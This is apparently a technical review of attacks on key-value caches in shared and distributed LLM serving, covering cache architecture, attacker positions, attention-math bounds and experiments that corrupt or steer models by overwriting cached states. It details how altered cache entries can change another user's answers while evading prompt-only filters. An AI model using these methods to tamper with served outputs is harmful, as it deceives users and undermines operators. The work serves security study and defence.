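# Tampering with key-value caches in shared and distributed language model serving

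## How serving systems store, share and move attention caches

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer of the network. The software that runs the model for users keeps these vectors in memory, in a key-value (KV) cache, so it does not have to recompute them.

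Early serving systems kept a cache on one graphics processor (GPU) and dropped it when the request ended. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *LMCache* that operators now save caches for later requests to reuse, and send caches between machines in the middle of a request. A cache saved from one user's request may be reused for another user's.

A model's answers depend on the vectors in its cache. Someone who could change those vectors, or make the server load the wrong ones, might change another user's answers without altering the prompt or the model's weights. How far this is possible depends on where the cached states are stored, how the software looks them up, and who can access them in transit.

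### Keys, queries and values

Attention is the part of the network in which a token draws on the tokens before it. In each layer the model turns the vector that represents a token into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. For the token at position $p$, with vectors of length $d$:

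$$o_p=\sum_{j\le p} a_{pj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{pj}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i\le p}\exp(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

The weights $a_{pj}$ are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of values. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) write the same operation for all tokens at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt d)V$ in *SMARTGEN*. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

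The sum stops at $p$, so a token's key and value don't change when later tokens are added, which makes caching possible. (The model uses each query only once, so it doesn't need to be cached.) But from the second layer upward, a token's key and value come from a vector that already mixes in the earlier text. The cached entry for the word "bank" after a page about rivers therefore differs from the entry for the same word after a page about loans. Most of the rules for safe reuse follow from this dependence on earlier text.

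Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, fills the cache and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and for each one it reads the entire cache and appends one more key and value per layer and head. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but during decode they mostly wait for data from memory.

### How large the cache is

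Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 heads' worth of keys and values. Each vector has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. Counting keys and values:

$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=128\ \text{KiB per token}$$

Sixteen tokens take 2 MiB of cache, and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, around 6,000 words of English, takes 1 GiB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has room for fewer than sixty such prompts once the model's weights are loaded. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 12 GB for 100,000 tokens.

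Larger models usually need more cache memory. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, put Llama-3.1-70B at 320 KiB per token, or about 21 GB for a context of 64,000 tokens. Some newer designs need less because they compress the vectors, but one request can still take gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far bigger model than either Llama, needs 9.2 GB for 128,000 tokens, according to Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *SAC*.

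Discarding a cache and recomputing it is slow. Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) report in *CacheBlend* that prefill for 4,000 tokens takes three seconds on a 34-billion-parameter Llama with a single A40 GPU. Much of this work also repeats earlier computation. Coding agents are the extreme case because they add a short tool result to a long history at every turn. In a trace of 4,300 sessions that Yoon and Yu cite, the median context was 66,700 tokens and the median new input was only 1,100.

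So operators move caches to cheaper memory and load them back. Ding and colleagues measured how much time this saves. Loading from the server's main memory was 1.5 to 100 times as fast as recomputing, with the largest gain on a 405-billion-parameter model. Loading from disk was at most 9.7 times as fast, and it was slower than recomputing for the 8-billion-parameter model with short prompts. The team works at Marvell and was making the case for Marvell's memory hardware. But given the bandwidths of main memory and disk, we would expect loading from main memory to save time and loading from disk to be of doubtful benefit for small models.

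In real traffic, some cached blocks are also reused far more often than others. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, released a trace of 23,608 requests to Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When all requests shared one large cache pool, 55% of lookups found a match. More than half of the stored blocks were never reused, while a few were used tens of thousands of times. An error in one of those few would affect many conversations.

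### Paged blocks and block tables

Requests differ in length and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so reserving one continuous stretch of GPU memory per request wastes a lot of memory. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine (the program that runs the model), borrows a solution from operating systems. It divides cache memory into fixed-size blocks, often of 16 token positions, and gives each request whichever blocks are free.

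The engine then uses a block table to record where it stored the keys and values. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes this table as a form of address translation. Each active request has one row. Entry $i$ in the row holds the number of the physical block that stores the request's $i$-th group of 16 tokens, counting from zero. To find the key and value at position $p$, the engine reads entry $\lfloor p/16\rfloor$ and goes to slot $p \bmod 16$ in that block. For position 37, it uses entry 2 and slot 5, so if entry 2 contains 914, the GPU reads slot 5 of block 914.

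An entry is a 32-bit integer. Any number within the range of the pool points to a real block, so a corrupted entry can look valid and lead to another request's states, as Wang and colleagues observe. vLLM's older model runner keeps the table in the server's main memory and copies the active rows to the GPU before each step. The newer runner, which has been the default for dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) since version 0.25, keeps the table in GPU memory from the start.

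### Finding a cached prefix again

When a thousand users of a service send prompts that begin with the same company instructions, the states for those opening tokens are identical, because later tokens cannot affect them. The server can therefore compute these states once and reuse them, which is called prefix caching.

vLLM finds reusable blocks with hashes, short fingerprints of data. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine computes the key for block $i$ from three ingredients:

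$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\ \text{tokens in block } i,\ \text{extras})$$

Because each hash includes the previous one, $h_i$ depends on every token from the start of the prompt to the end of block $i$. The same sixteen tokens after a different opening get a different hash, as they should, because their attention keys and values also differ. The extras separate requests whose tokens match but whose cached states differ, or that should not share a cache. They include a fingerprint of any image in the prompt, the identity of an adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model), and an optional cache salt that only certain users hold.

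Only full blocks can be reused. In one of vLLM's worked examples, the block size is 4, and a new 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier request. The engine reuses the two full blocks that hold the first 8 tokens and computes the other 6. It writes the numbers of the two existing blocks into the new request's row, so both requests read the same physical memory. A counter on each block records how many requests are using it. When the counter falls to zero, the block joins a queue of free blocks. A user's cached states therefore stay in memory after the request that made them ends, and the engine can still find them until it needs the space.

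Reusing a cache does not change the model's answer if the match is correct and the memory is intact. A correct match depends on the hash. If two different texts hashed to the same key, they would share states that are correct for only one of them, so vLLM made the cryptographic function SHA-256 its default in version 0.11.

SGLang, the other major open-source engine, uses a radix tree instead. SGLang's *HiCache System Design and Optimization* describes a tree in which each node represents a run of consecutive tokens and points to their cached states, and a path from the root represents a prompt. For a new request, the engine walks down the tree, comparing the incoming tokens with each node's tokens, and splits a node at the point where they differ. This local comparison uses the tokens themselves, so a hash collision cannot cause a false match at this step.

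### Shared cache tiers

A cache in one GPU's memory helps only the requests that reach that GPU. A shared cache tier stores states outside any single server process, so that many servers can load them. Software called a connector copies states between the engine and this storage.

LMCache is an open-source layer of this kind. It can keep caches in main memory, on local or remote disks, in the database Redis or in cloud object storage. When a request arrives at a vLLM server that uses LMCache, the scheduler first checks through the connector how many of the request's opening tokens have states in the outside store. The engine treats these tokens exactly like hits in its own prefix cache and skips their prefill. The connector loads the stored states into GPU blocks, the model computes states for the remaining tokens, and the connector saves the new states for later requests.

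LMCache combines small cache blocks into larger chunks before transferring them, because small transfers have lower throughput. A 16-token block for Llama-3.1-8B occupies only 64 KiB in each layer. Liu and colleagues cite measurements on a fast network where 64 KB messages reached 4 GB per second and 16 MB messages reached 49 GB per second. Each LMCache chunk covers 256 tokens across several layers, which for this model comes to 32 MiB when it includes every layer. LMCache also has a central controller that records which server holds the cache for which tokens and can move, compress, pin or delete that data on command.

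Mooncake, the platform behind Kimi, builds its cache pool from the main memory and solid-state disks of the GPU machines. Each block has a hash that covers its own tokens and all tokens before it, as in vLLM. According to the Mooncake documentation, a master service running as a separate process allocates space across the cluster and records what is stored where.

SGLang's HiCache stores caches in three levels, modeled on a processor's caches: GPU memory, main memory, and distributed storage. SGLang's *HiCache Best Practices* says that the first two levels are private to each engine, so even two engines on the same machine cannot share them. Only the third level is shared between servers. The engine checks its private levels first, then queries the shared storage for the next part of the prompt and fetches it if the match is longer than a threshold (256 tokens by default). When it writes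 back, it sends only what the shared level does not already have. Ordinary write-back therefore does not replace an existing entry, though the documentation does not state this, and a bad first copy could stay in the store until something evicts or deletes it.

The rule for reuse also changes at this boundary. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that on a local miss, the connector derives its own key from the tokens and any other information it has about the request. That key, rather than the engine's, then determines which requests across the fleet count as the same, and connectors may have less information than the engine does.

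A newer type of pool avoids network messages. SAC, a system by Ma and colleagues, stores caches in memory that several servers reach over a hardware link called CXL and address almost as if it were their own. The same shared memory also holds the index of where each entry is stored.

### From prefill machines to decode machines

Large operators often run prefill and decode on different machines because the two strain the hardware in different ways. This setup, called disaggregated serving, stops one user's long prompt from stalling everyone else's output, but the KV cache has to cross the network before decode can start.

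The 1 GiB cache of the 8,192-token prompt takes about a third of a second to transfer at 25 gigabits per second, the speed Luo and colleagues found typical of rented cloud machines. It takes 24 milliseconds at the 45 GB per second that Yoon and Yu assume for a 400-gigabit link. For 48,000 tokens on the slower network, Luo and colleagues measured transfers that took 6.5 times as long as the prefill. Any security check that slows the transfer adds to this delay.

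Mooncake hides part of the delay by streaming the cache layer by layer. While the prefill machine computes one layer, a background process sends the previous layers to the decode machine's main memory. The request joins the decode queue only after the whole cache has arrived.

NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates engines such as vLLM and SGLang across a cluster, moves states directly from one GPU's memory to another's through a library called NIXL. According to NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving*, the prefill worker first returns a small set of transfer details to a router, which attaches them to the request it sends to the decode worker. For vLLM, these details are block numbers and the prefill worker's address, while for SGLang they are a host, a port and a room number that the two workers use to connect.

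vLLM's own connector for NIXL works by pulling. The two servers introduce themselves over a side channel, and the decode server then reads the listed blocks out of the prefill server's memory. vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* adds some practical rules. If a user cancels and the decode server never collects the blocks, the prefill server holds them for 480 seconds by default before releasing them. If a load fails, the decode server either rejects the request, which is the default, or recomputes the missing blocks itself. Both options deal with states that fail to arrive; a transfer that completes with the wrong contents is another matter.

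### Reusing a text wherever it appears

Prefix caching is of limited use for retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which an application searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and places several of them in the prompt. The same passages recur across questions, but in different combinations and orders. Usually only the first passage can be reused, because a passage's cached states depend on all the text before it.

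Position-independent reuse gets around this by accepting an approximation. The server stores the states of each passage, or chunk, and inserts them wherever the chunk appears. CacheBlend looks up each chunk by a hash of its own text, regardless of what came before it. The stored attention keys need one correction, because models like Llama encode a token's position by rotating its key through an angle proportional to that position. The software rotates each key by the angle that matches its change in position, which takes almost no computation.

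The loss of context is harder to repair. Yao and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains one chunk about Messi's World Cup goals, another about Ronaldo's, and a question about the difference. The two chunks' caches were computed separately, so no token in the second chunk had attended to the first, and the model's output was rambling and never reached the answer.

CacheBlend corrects reused chunks by recomputing a small share of their tokens in the new context. At the first layer, it compares fresh vectors with the stored ones and selects the tokens that changed most. It recomputes those tokens at the next layer, narrows the selection, and repeats the process through the remaining layers. By default, it recomputes about 15% of tokens. At this setting, scores on question answering and summarisation stayed within 0.03 of full recomputation (on scales from 0 to 1), and the first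 token arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner.

The other 85% or so of the entries stay as they were stored, apart from the rotation, so it matters how they were computed. *QCFuse* (2026), a system of the same family, runs the model on each chunk alone before serving begins, so the stored states encode no other text. Yao and colleagues' system also saves new chunks while answering requests. If other text precedes such a chunk in the request, the chunk's states partly encode that text, and the result may be called a conditioned cache. Its key is the hash of the chunk, which doesn't depend on the preceding text.

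### One request from start to finish

In this example, a cluster runs Dynamo with vLLM workers, Llama-3.1-8B, and LMCache as its shared tier. A user sends a prompt of 8,192 tokens. The first 6,144 are instructions and a long document that another user sent earlier. NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* describes the main path of a request through Dynamo. With the shared tier added, the cached states move as follows.

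1. The frontend converts the text to tokens. The request has no cached states yet.
2. The router checks its record of which worker holds which blocks and picks a prefill worker (a lookup). With HiCache in place of LMCache, this record can even include the level of storage each block is on, as NVIDIA's *Using HiCache* explains.
3. The prefill worker hashes the prompt block by block and searches its own GPU memory (a second lookup). Suppose it finds nothing.
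4. The connector derives its own keys and queries LMCache, which holds 24 matching chunks of 256 tokens (a third lookup).
5. LMCache sends those chunks, 768 MiB in all. The connector writes them into 384 GPU blocks, and the engine enters the block numbers in the request's row of the block table.
6. The worker runs prefill on the remaining 2,048 tokens and stores their states, another 256 MiB, in 128 new blocks. The connector copies these to LMCache for future requests.
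7. The prefill worker returns its address and the block numbers to the router, which adds them to the decode request. No keys or values move here, but the numbers decide which memory the decode worker will read.
8. The decode worker pulls all 512 blocks, 1 GiB, into its own GPU memory and records their new locations in its own block table.
9. The decode worker generates the answer. It reads the whole cache for every token and stores a new key and value each time.
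10. The request ends. Both workers free their blocks, whose contents remain available for reuse until something overwrites them.

Damage could spread at step 6. The 2,048 new tokens attend to the 6,144 loaded ones, so if the loaded states are wrong, the new ones will be wrong too, and LMCache will store them under keys computed from correct tokens. A checksum could confirm that a chunk has not changed since the connector saved it, but checking that it was correct when saved requires running prefill again, which defeats the purpose of the cache.

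### Who could reach the cached states

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which fails when someone alters data without authorisation, from confidentiality, which fails when someone reads it without authorisation. In BlockJack, Wang and colleagues show that changing one entry in a block table can breach either. If the entry belongs to the attacker's request, the attacker's answer draws on the victim's cached text and can reveal it, which breaches confidentiality. If it belongs to the victim's request, the victim's answer draws on text the attacker supplied, which breaches integrity. A defence against one kind of breach does not necessarily protect against the other. For example, encrypting a cache store hides its contents from a thief, but unless the scheme also authenticates the data, the server may accept altered contents without detecting the change.

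What an attacker can do depends mostly on access, and four positions cover the published work. The most common is that of a tenant, a user or organisation that shares the system with others it has no reason to trust and can only send requests. A tenant cannot write to the cache directly, but it chooses the tokens, which determine the states the server computes and the keys it stores them under. Any tampering therefore has to work through the rules for matching and reuse in steps 2 to 4. A tenant can also see response times. In one setting that Song and colleagues study, the attacker's requests go to a different server than the victim's, and the attacker threatens only confidentiality, using just the delay before the first token to infer which prompts the victim has cached.

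An attacker may also run a process on the same hardware as the serving system. Cloud providers put unrelated customers on the same physical machines and rely on the operating system and the hardware to keep their memory separate. The attacker's process may still be able to alter memory it has no permission to write. The best-known technique is Rowhammer, in which rapid repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker could target the cached vectors or the block table, but would have to flip the right bit at the right time.

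An attacker who can reach the cluster network or shared storage can target steps 4 to 8, where states and block numbers travel between machines or are stored outside any engine. The attacker might be an intruder who has taken over a minor service in the data centre, or an employee with access to the storage system. Whether they can replace a chunk or redirect a transfer depends on what the connectors and stores check, which varies by product.

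The last attacker controls the server process itself and can write any value into the cache at any time. This attacker could also change the prompt, the weights or the finished answer, so tampering with the cache adds little power, except perhaps that it is harder to detect. Researchers often give themselves this access in experiments because it is the simplest way to test how a model reacts to altered cache values. Their results measure the effect of a change, but separate evidence is needed to show that an outsider could have made it.

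## What the mathematics of attention says about altered cache entries

In the attention formula, changing a token's cached key alters only the weight $a_{pj}$ that later tokens give it, while changing its cached value alters only what that weight multiplies.

### A worked example with two tokens

If two cached tokens in one head have scores, $q\cdot k/\sqrt d$, of 2 and 1, their weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=0.73$ and 0.27. If their values, simplified here to single numbers, are +1 and −1, the output is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

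Now suppose someone alters the second token's key so that its score rises by 2. The scores become 2 and 3, the weights swap, and the output is −0.46. The first token's key and value are unchanged, but the token loses most of its weight because the weights must add up to one.

To get the same output by changing only the second value, the attacker would have to move it from −1 to about −4.4, because the token still has only 27% of the weight. But changing values can move the output further than changing keys can. No matter how the attacker changes the keys, the output is still a weighted average of the existing values, so here it stays between −1 and +1. Changing the second value to −100 would move the output to about −26.

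Adding a vector $\delta$ to a key shifts its score by $q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d$, which may be positive for one later token's query $q$ and negative for another's. Adding a vector to a value pushes the head's output in the same direction for every later token, in proportion to the attention weight on that entry. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will ask can therefore predict the direction of the effect more easily when altering a value than when altering a key.

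### How far a small key change can reach

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, study changes to cached keys under the name Malicious Token Injection. Their analysis starts from a key change of length at most $\varepsilon$. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

$$|\Delta s|=\frac{|q\cdot\delta|}{\sqrt d}\le\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

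The paper correctly absorbs the constant $\sqrt d$ into $\varepsilon$ and writes the limit as $\varepsilon\lVert q\rVert$. If the constant is written out separately, the shift of 2 in the example requires $\varepsilon\lVert q\rVert$ to be at least 22.6 for 128-dimensional vectors.

The paper then gives the same limit for the next-token logits, the scores from which the model chooses its next token, but that doesn't follow. There is one attention score per cached token and one logit per entry in the model's vocabulary, and most of the network lies between them. Multiplying both values in the example by 100 leaves the attention scores and their limit unchanged, but the output now moves from 46 to −46. The inequality can't cover both cases because it has no term for the values. The version for several heads adds the size of the output projection, the matrix that combines the heads, but still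 omits the values and the later layers.

A limit that does hold for a single head, with the query fixed and each key changed by at most $\varepsilon$, is

$$\lVert\Delta o\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\max_j\lVert v_j\rVert$$

because if no score moves by more than some amount, the absolute changes in the weights add up to no more than that amount. To reach the logits, one would multiply by the size of the output projection and then by the most that each later layer can enlarge a difference. If each of 31 further layers could double it, the limit would grow two-billion-fold and rule out nothing of interest. Hossain and colleagues argue that layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between layers, does not enlarge differences as long as the variance stays away from zero. That condition caps the enlargement without preventing it. Normalisation divides by the standard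 deviation, so if this is 0.1, a difference can become ten times larger.

Even a correct upper bound would not show what a skilled attacker could achieve. Hossain and colleagues exclude optimised changes from their theory, and report that the deviations they measured were far below their bound. We would expect this for random noise, because in 128 dimensions the dot product of a random vector with the query is typically about one eleventh of the maximum. An attacker can reach the maximum by pointing the change along the query. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal logits, even a very small change can switch which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Someone who can write to the cache also has no obvious reason to keep the change small.

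### Training cache entries to steer a fixed model

Much of the evidence about what an attacker could do with complete control over some cache entries comes from people who train such entries for legitimate purposes.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adapts a model to a new task without changing its weights. It places a few artificial positions before the input and trains only the keys and values at those positions, in every layer, to make the desired output more likely on example inputs. This works because every later token attends to the artificial entries in every layer, so they can influence the output at each one.

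In GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, a prefix of about 250,000 trained numbers scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, on a task that turns tables of restaurant data into sentences. Retraining the whole model scored 68.2. The prefix did slightly worse than full retraining at summarising news. Training only the input vectors and letting the model compute the deeper states scored at most 62.2 on the restaurant task, so direct access to every layer helped considerably. Li and Liang also tried putting the trained entries after the input, where they could influence only the answer. This scored up to 67.9, which suggests that an attacker who reaches a cache after prefill would not be much less effective.

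A trained vector can also make a model produce one particular text. Kuratov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single input vector from which Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct up to 1,568 tokens, or nearly 800 tokens chosen at random. Accuracy was measured by giving the model the correct preceding text at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that when the model had to continue from its own output, an error in the first or second token often made the rest of the text wrong. Their method extends the target one token at a time and requires perfect reproduction, and it reached an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors. Someone who can write to the cache could store the keys and values that the model computes from such a vector. They would also have more freedom, since one token's cache entry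 in Llama-3.1-8B contains 65,536 numbers and an input vector only 4,096.

Placing one of these vectors in front of an ordinary prompt moderately reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the model lost almost all of its ability on tasks where it had to write out its answers. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would also have to train the vector to preserve normal behaviour.

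In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025) train a small KV cache to stand in for a long document. They run two copies of the same fixed model, one with part of the document in its prompt and one with only the trained cache, and adjust the cache until their predictions agree on a wide range of synthetic conversations. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), the trained cache is 10 to 100 times smaller than the original context. Existing inference servers need only minimal changes to use it, because it loads into ordinary cache slots through the mechanism for cached prefixes. That mechanism evidently doesn't require cache entries to come from real tokens.

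### What added entries cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a limit on this kind of control. Add one entry with value $v_0$ to a cache, and let $\alpha$ be the weight that a later token gives it. The new entry adds one term to the denominator of every weight, so all the old weights shrink by the same factor, $1-\alpha$, and the output is

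$$o'_p=\alpha\,v_0+(1-\alpha)\,o_p$$

In the two-token example, adding a third entry with a score of 3 and a value of −1 gives that entry 67% of the weight. The original tokens keep 24% and 9%, in the same ratio as before, but the output falls from 0.46 to −0.51. In that layer, an added entry can reduce the weight on the other tokens and pull the output towards its own value, but it cannot give the second token more weight than the first. Adding $n$ entries can pull the output only towards a weighted average of their values.

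Experiments on small models tested the consequences. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full retraining taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix of one entry scored 0%, because the new task requires attending to the largest digits first. Another model had learned four tasks from inputs that didn't indicate which one to do, and a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. Counting how often each digit occurs required a new skill, and a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on it, while an adapter with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%.

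This limit would not reassure a victim much, because a false claim or a product recommendation requires no new skill, and the experiments show that prefixes are good at selecting existing ones. The theorem also covers only added entries. An attacker who overwrites the keys of existing tokens can reverse their relative weights, as the first example showed. The theorem still holds for tokens the attacker cannot reach, such as a victim's new question after a tampered prefix, but only in the first layer. After that, the vectors entering each layer contain the pull from the layer before. Petrov and colleagues show that this can change attention between untouched tokens, though less flexibly than retraining could.

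A long prompt also offers some protection. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that a prefix can significantly change the overall attention pattern of real language models, and that its influence shrinks when the input is long relative to the prefix. But an attacker can compensate by giving an altered entry a higher attention score. If 10,000 other tokens have equal scores, a single entry needs a score only 9.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 10,000) to receive half the attention weight.

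Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, agree that some limitations of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate a broad class of continuous functions, given the right vectors before the input. This is consistent with the limit described by Petrov and colleagues, because the model doesn't need to attend to its input in a new way. The prefix works as a lookup table in which each vector represents one sample point and the function's value there, and attention averages the values of the points nearest the query.

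Such a table can get very long. For a function of ten variables at the smoothest setting the theorem covers, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ with the number of vectors $n$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many vectors. The theorem proves that suitable entries exist, but the experiments with trained prefixes are better evidence of what someone could find in practice.

### Steering with a single addition

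Prefix tuning requires a training run. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, get an effect with simple arithmetic. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the worked examples show their reasoning, and average the differences between the cached keys and between the cached values at the last token. This gives two vectors per layer, $S^k$ and $S^v$. After prefill on a new prompt, they change one token's entry in every layer, once:

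$$k^*=k+c^k S^k,\qquad v^*=v+c^v S^v$$

On one small Llama model, coefficients of about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values worked best. Accuracy changed little when the key coefficient was zero, which suggests that most of the effect came from changing the values.

The change lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from an average of 156 tokens to 297. In a separate test on a 360-million-parameter model, the team extracted vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions. The answers matched the intended style 95% of the time for step-by-step reasoning and for causal chains, but only 15% of the time for a less common format with bracketed labels. Accuracy rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. On Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 66% to 74% on a set of mathematics problems.

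So a change to one position can affect a whole answer, even on a large model. But Belitsky and colleagues were steering the form of the answer. They didn't test whether someone could make a model assert a particular falsehood to one user, which is a different and probably harder goal.

### Entries that match no text

In all these methods, the altered entries can take any numerical values, including ones that no text would produce. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, while the cache entry for one token takes up 1,048,576 bits. A cache of $n$ tokens therefore has $2^{1{,}048{,}576\,n}$ possible contents, but there are at most $2^{17n}$ possible texts of that length, so almost none of those contents come from any such text.

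*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for the vectors from which each layer computes its keys and values. Adding a steering vector to them yields, with probability one, a state that no prompt produces exactly. Even a steering vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, and a prompt might still produce a state close enough to have the same effect.

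A filter that checks only the prompt cannot detect cache tampering, because the tampering leaves the prompt unchanged. This also applies to a conditioned cache, whose states come from real text, but partly from text that isn't in the victim's prompt.

Translating the cached states back into words might not reveal tampering either. When Mishra and colleagues matched steered states to the nearest tokens in three small models, they mostly recovered the original, harmless prompt. But the distance to those tokens was unusually large, so a check that measured it could have detected the steering.

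Mishra and colleagues also warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. This warning applies to shared caches because a tenant cannot store a trained prefix or add a steering vector.

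## Experiments that overwrite the cache directly

Researchers who give themselves write access to a cache find that ruining an answer takes little skill, but moving it to another subject works less reliably. No experiment described here gave an innocent user a particular harmful answer by altering part of a stored cache.

### Degrading an answer

Besides deriving the bound on small key changes, Hossain and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B. They altered cached keys, usually in a single layer, and left the values alone. They added random noise, rotated the keys (which keeps their length but changes which queries they match), or set them to zero. Zeroing a key leaves its token in the attention sum with a score of 0, although the paper describes it as removing the key. If the model had been ignoring the token because its score was negative, the token therefore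 gains weight.

The noise had its largest effect on SQuAD, a test in which the model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct words, fell from 77.4 to 7.2. The same noise lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 91.0% to 69.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Both results used noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, although the paper's description of its setup lists only values from 0.01 to 0.2. For a query whose coordinates are around 1 in size, the typical shift in an attention score equals the standard deviation of the noise. A shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides a token's weight by about 1.2 before normalisation, while a shift of 5.0 changes it by a factor of about 150, so attention lands on more or less random tokens. We would expect any model to fail at finding an exact phrase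 under those conditions. The results table also omits the name of the model that produced these scores.

Other changes had smaller or mixed effects. Rotation cut GPT-2 Medium's next-token accuracy by 16.7% on one dataset, while zeroing left LLaMA-2's accuracy unchanged on another. In a retrieval system, altering the cached states of the retrieved passages lowered a score for how well the evidence supported the answer from 0.32 to 0.29. Hossain and colleagues also tested the small model Phi-3 Mini as a multi-step agent. With or without the noise, it solved a third of its tasks in one framework and none in another, where the noise could not have lowered its score.

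The same paper tests three defences on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing: clearing part of the cache periodically, masking random entries, and averaging attention over time. GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-2 7B scored 60.0% under attack with each defence and with none. The table lists the damage from the undefended attack as zero, so the defences had no lost accuracy to recover. Each defence also faced a different kind of alteration, so the results can't be used to rank them. Gemma-7B scored 0% throughout, even without an attack, because its tokenizer didn't match the task's labels. These results don't support the claim that the defences partially mitigate corruption.

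A more deliberate attacker can do serious damage with less conspicuous changes. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied groups of language model agents that send each other KV caches along with short messages. With Qwen3-4B, the group answered 34% of 65 questions exactly right. The score fell to near zero when compromised agents sent random states or states scaled up eightfold. Brito and Baquero then optimised changes that kept the vectors at a normal length, and accuracy fell from 32% to 8%. Attackers could also steer the group towards a particular wrong answer in some cases, but they did this through false claims about the evidence.

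Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, summarise a related attack from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*. The attacker compares caches from successful runs with caches from runs that hostile text had derailed, averages the differences into a vector, and adds it to new caches. One such vector did 92% as much damage on new questions as on the questions used to build it. Changing keys and values together lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, keys alone by about 22, and values alone by less than 1.

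In steering experiments, the ranking is reversed, and editing values works better than editing keys. Belitsky and colleagues got most of their effect from values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that output coherence dropped to 27% when edits included the keys, while edits to values alone could steer the model. The two rankings are compatible because changing keys has less predictable effects, which tend to scramble an answer. An operator who watched only for falling accuracy could miss changes to the values.

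### Changing the subject

Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, inserted the states of a real text instead of noise. They first ran a Qwen 3 model on a request to explain the life cycle of a star and saved the cache. They then asked the same model for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the espresso answer, they overwrote the most recent stretch of the cache with an equally long stretch from the beginning of the star cache and let the model continue. They call this History Swapping.

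The experiment covered four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three maximum answer lengths. The swap took place 20%, 40% or 60% of the way to the maximum length and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache so far. It affected every layer, only the first quarter of the layers, or only the last quarter. Ganesh and colleagues detected changes of subject by comparing successive 60-token windows of the output with reference texts on coffee and stars. The output clearly shifted to stars in 64 of the 324 configurations (about 20%).

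In all 64, the swap covered every layer. The paper doesn't report how many configurations swapped every layer, but its parameter table suggests 108. Four models, three lengths, three moments and three swap sizes make 108 combinations for each of three layer settings, or 324 in total. If the total arose this way, 64 of 108 full-layer swaps changed the subject, or 59%. This inferred percentage describes the attack better than 20% does, because an attacker who knew that partial swaps failed wouldn't use them.

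On the same inference, larger models were no safer. The subject shifted in 17 of 27 full-layer runs on the 32-billion-parameter model and in 15 of 27 on the smallest. The rate may also be slightly too low, because most of the latest swaps probably never took place. They were due at about token 2,458, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but half of the answers ended by token 2,034 and three quarters by token 2,139. Leaving out all 12 full-layer configurations with the latest swap would raise the rate to two thirds.

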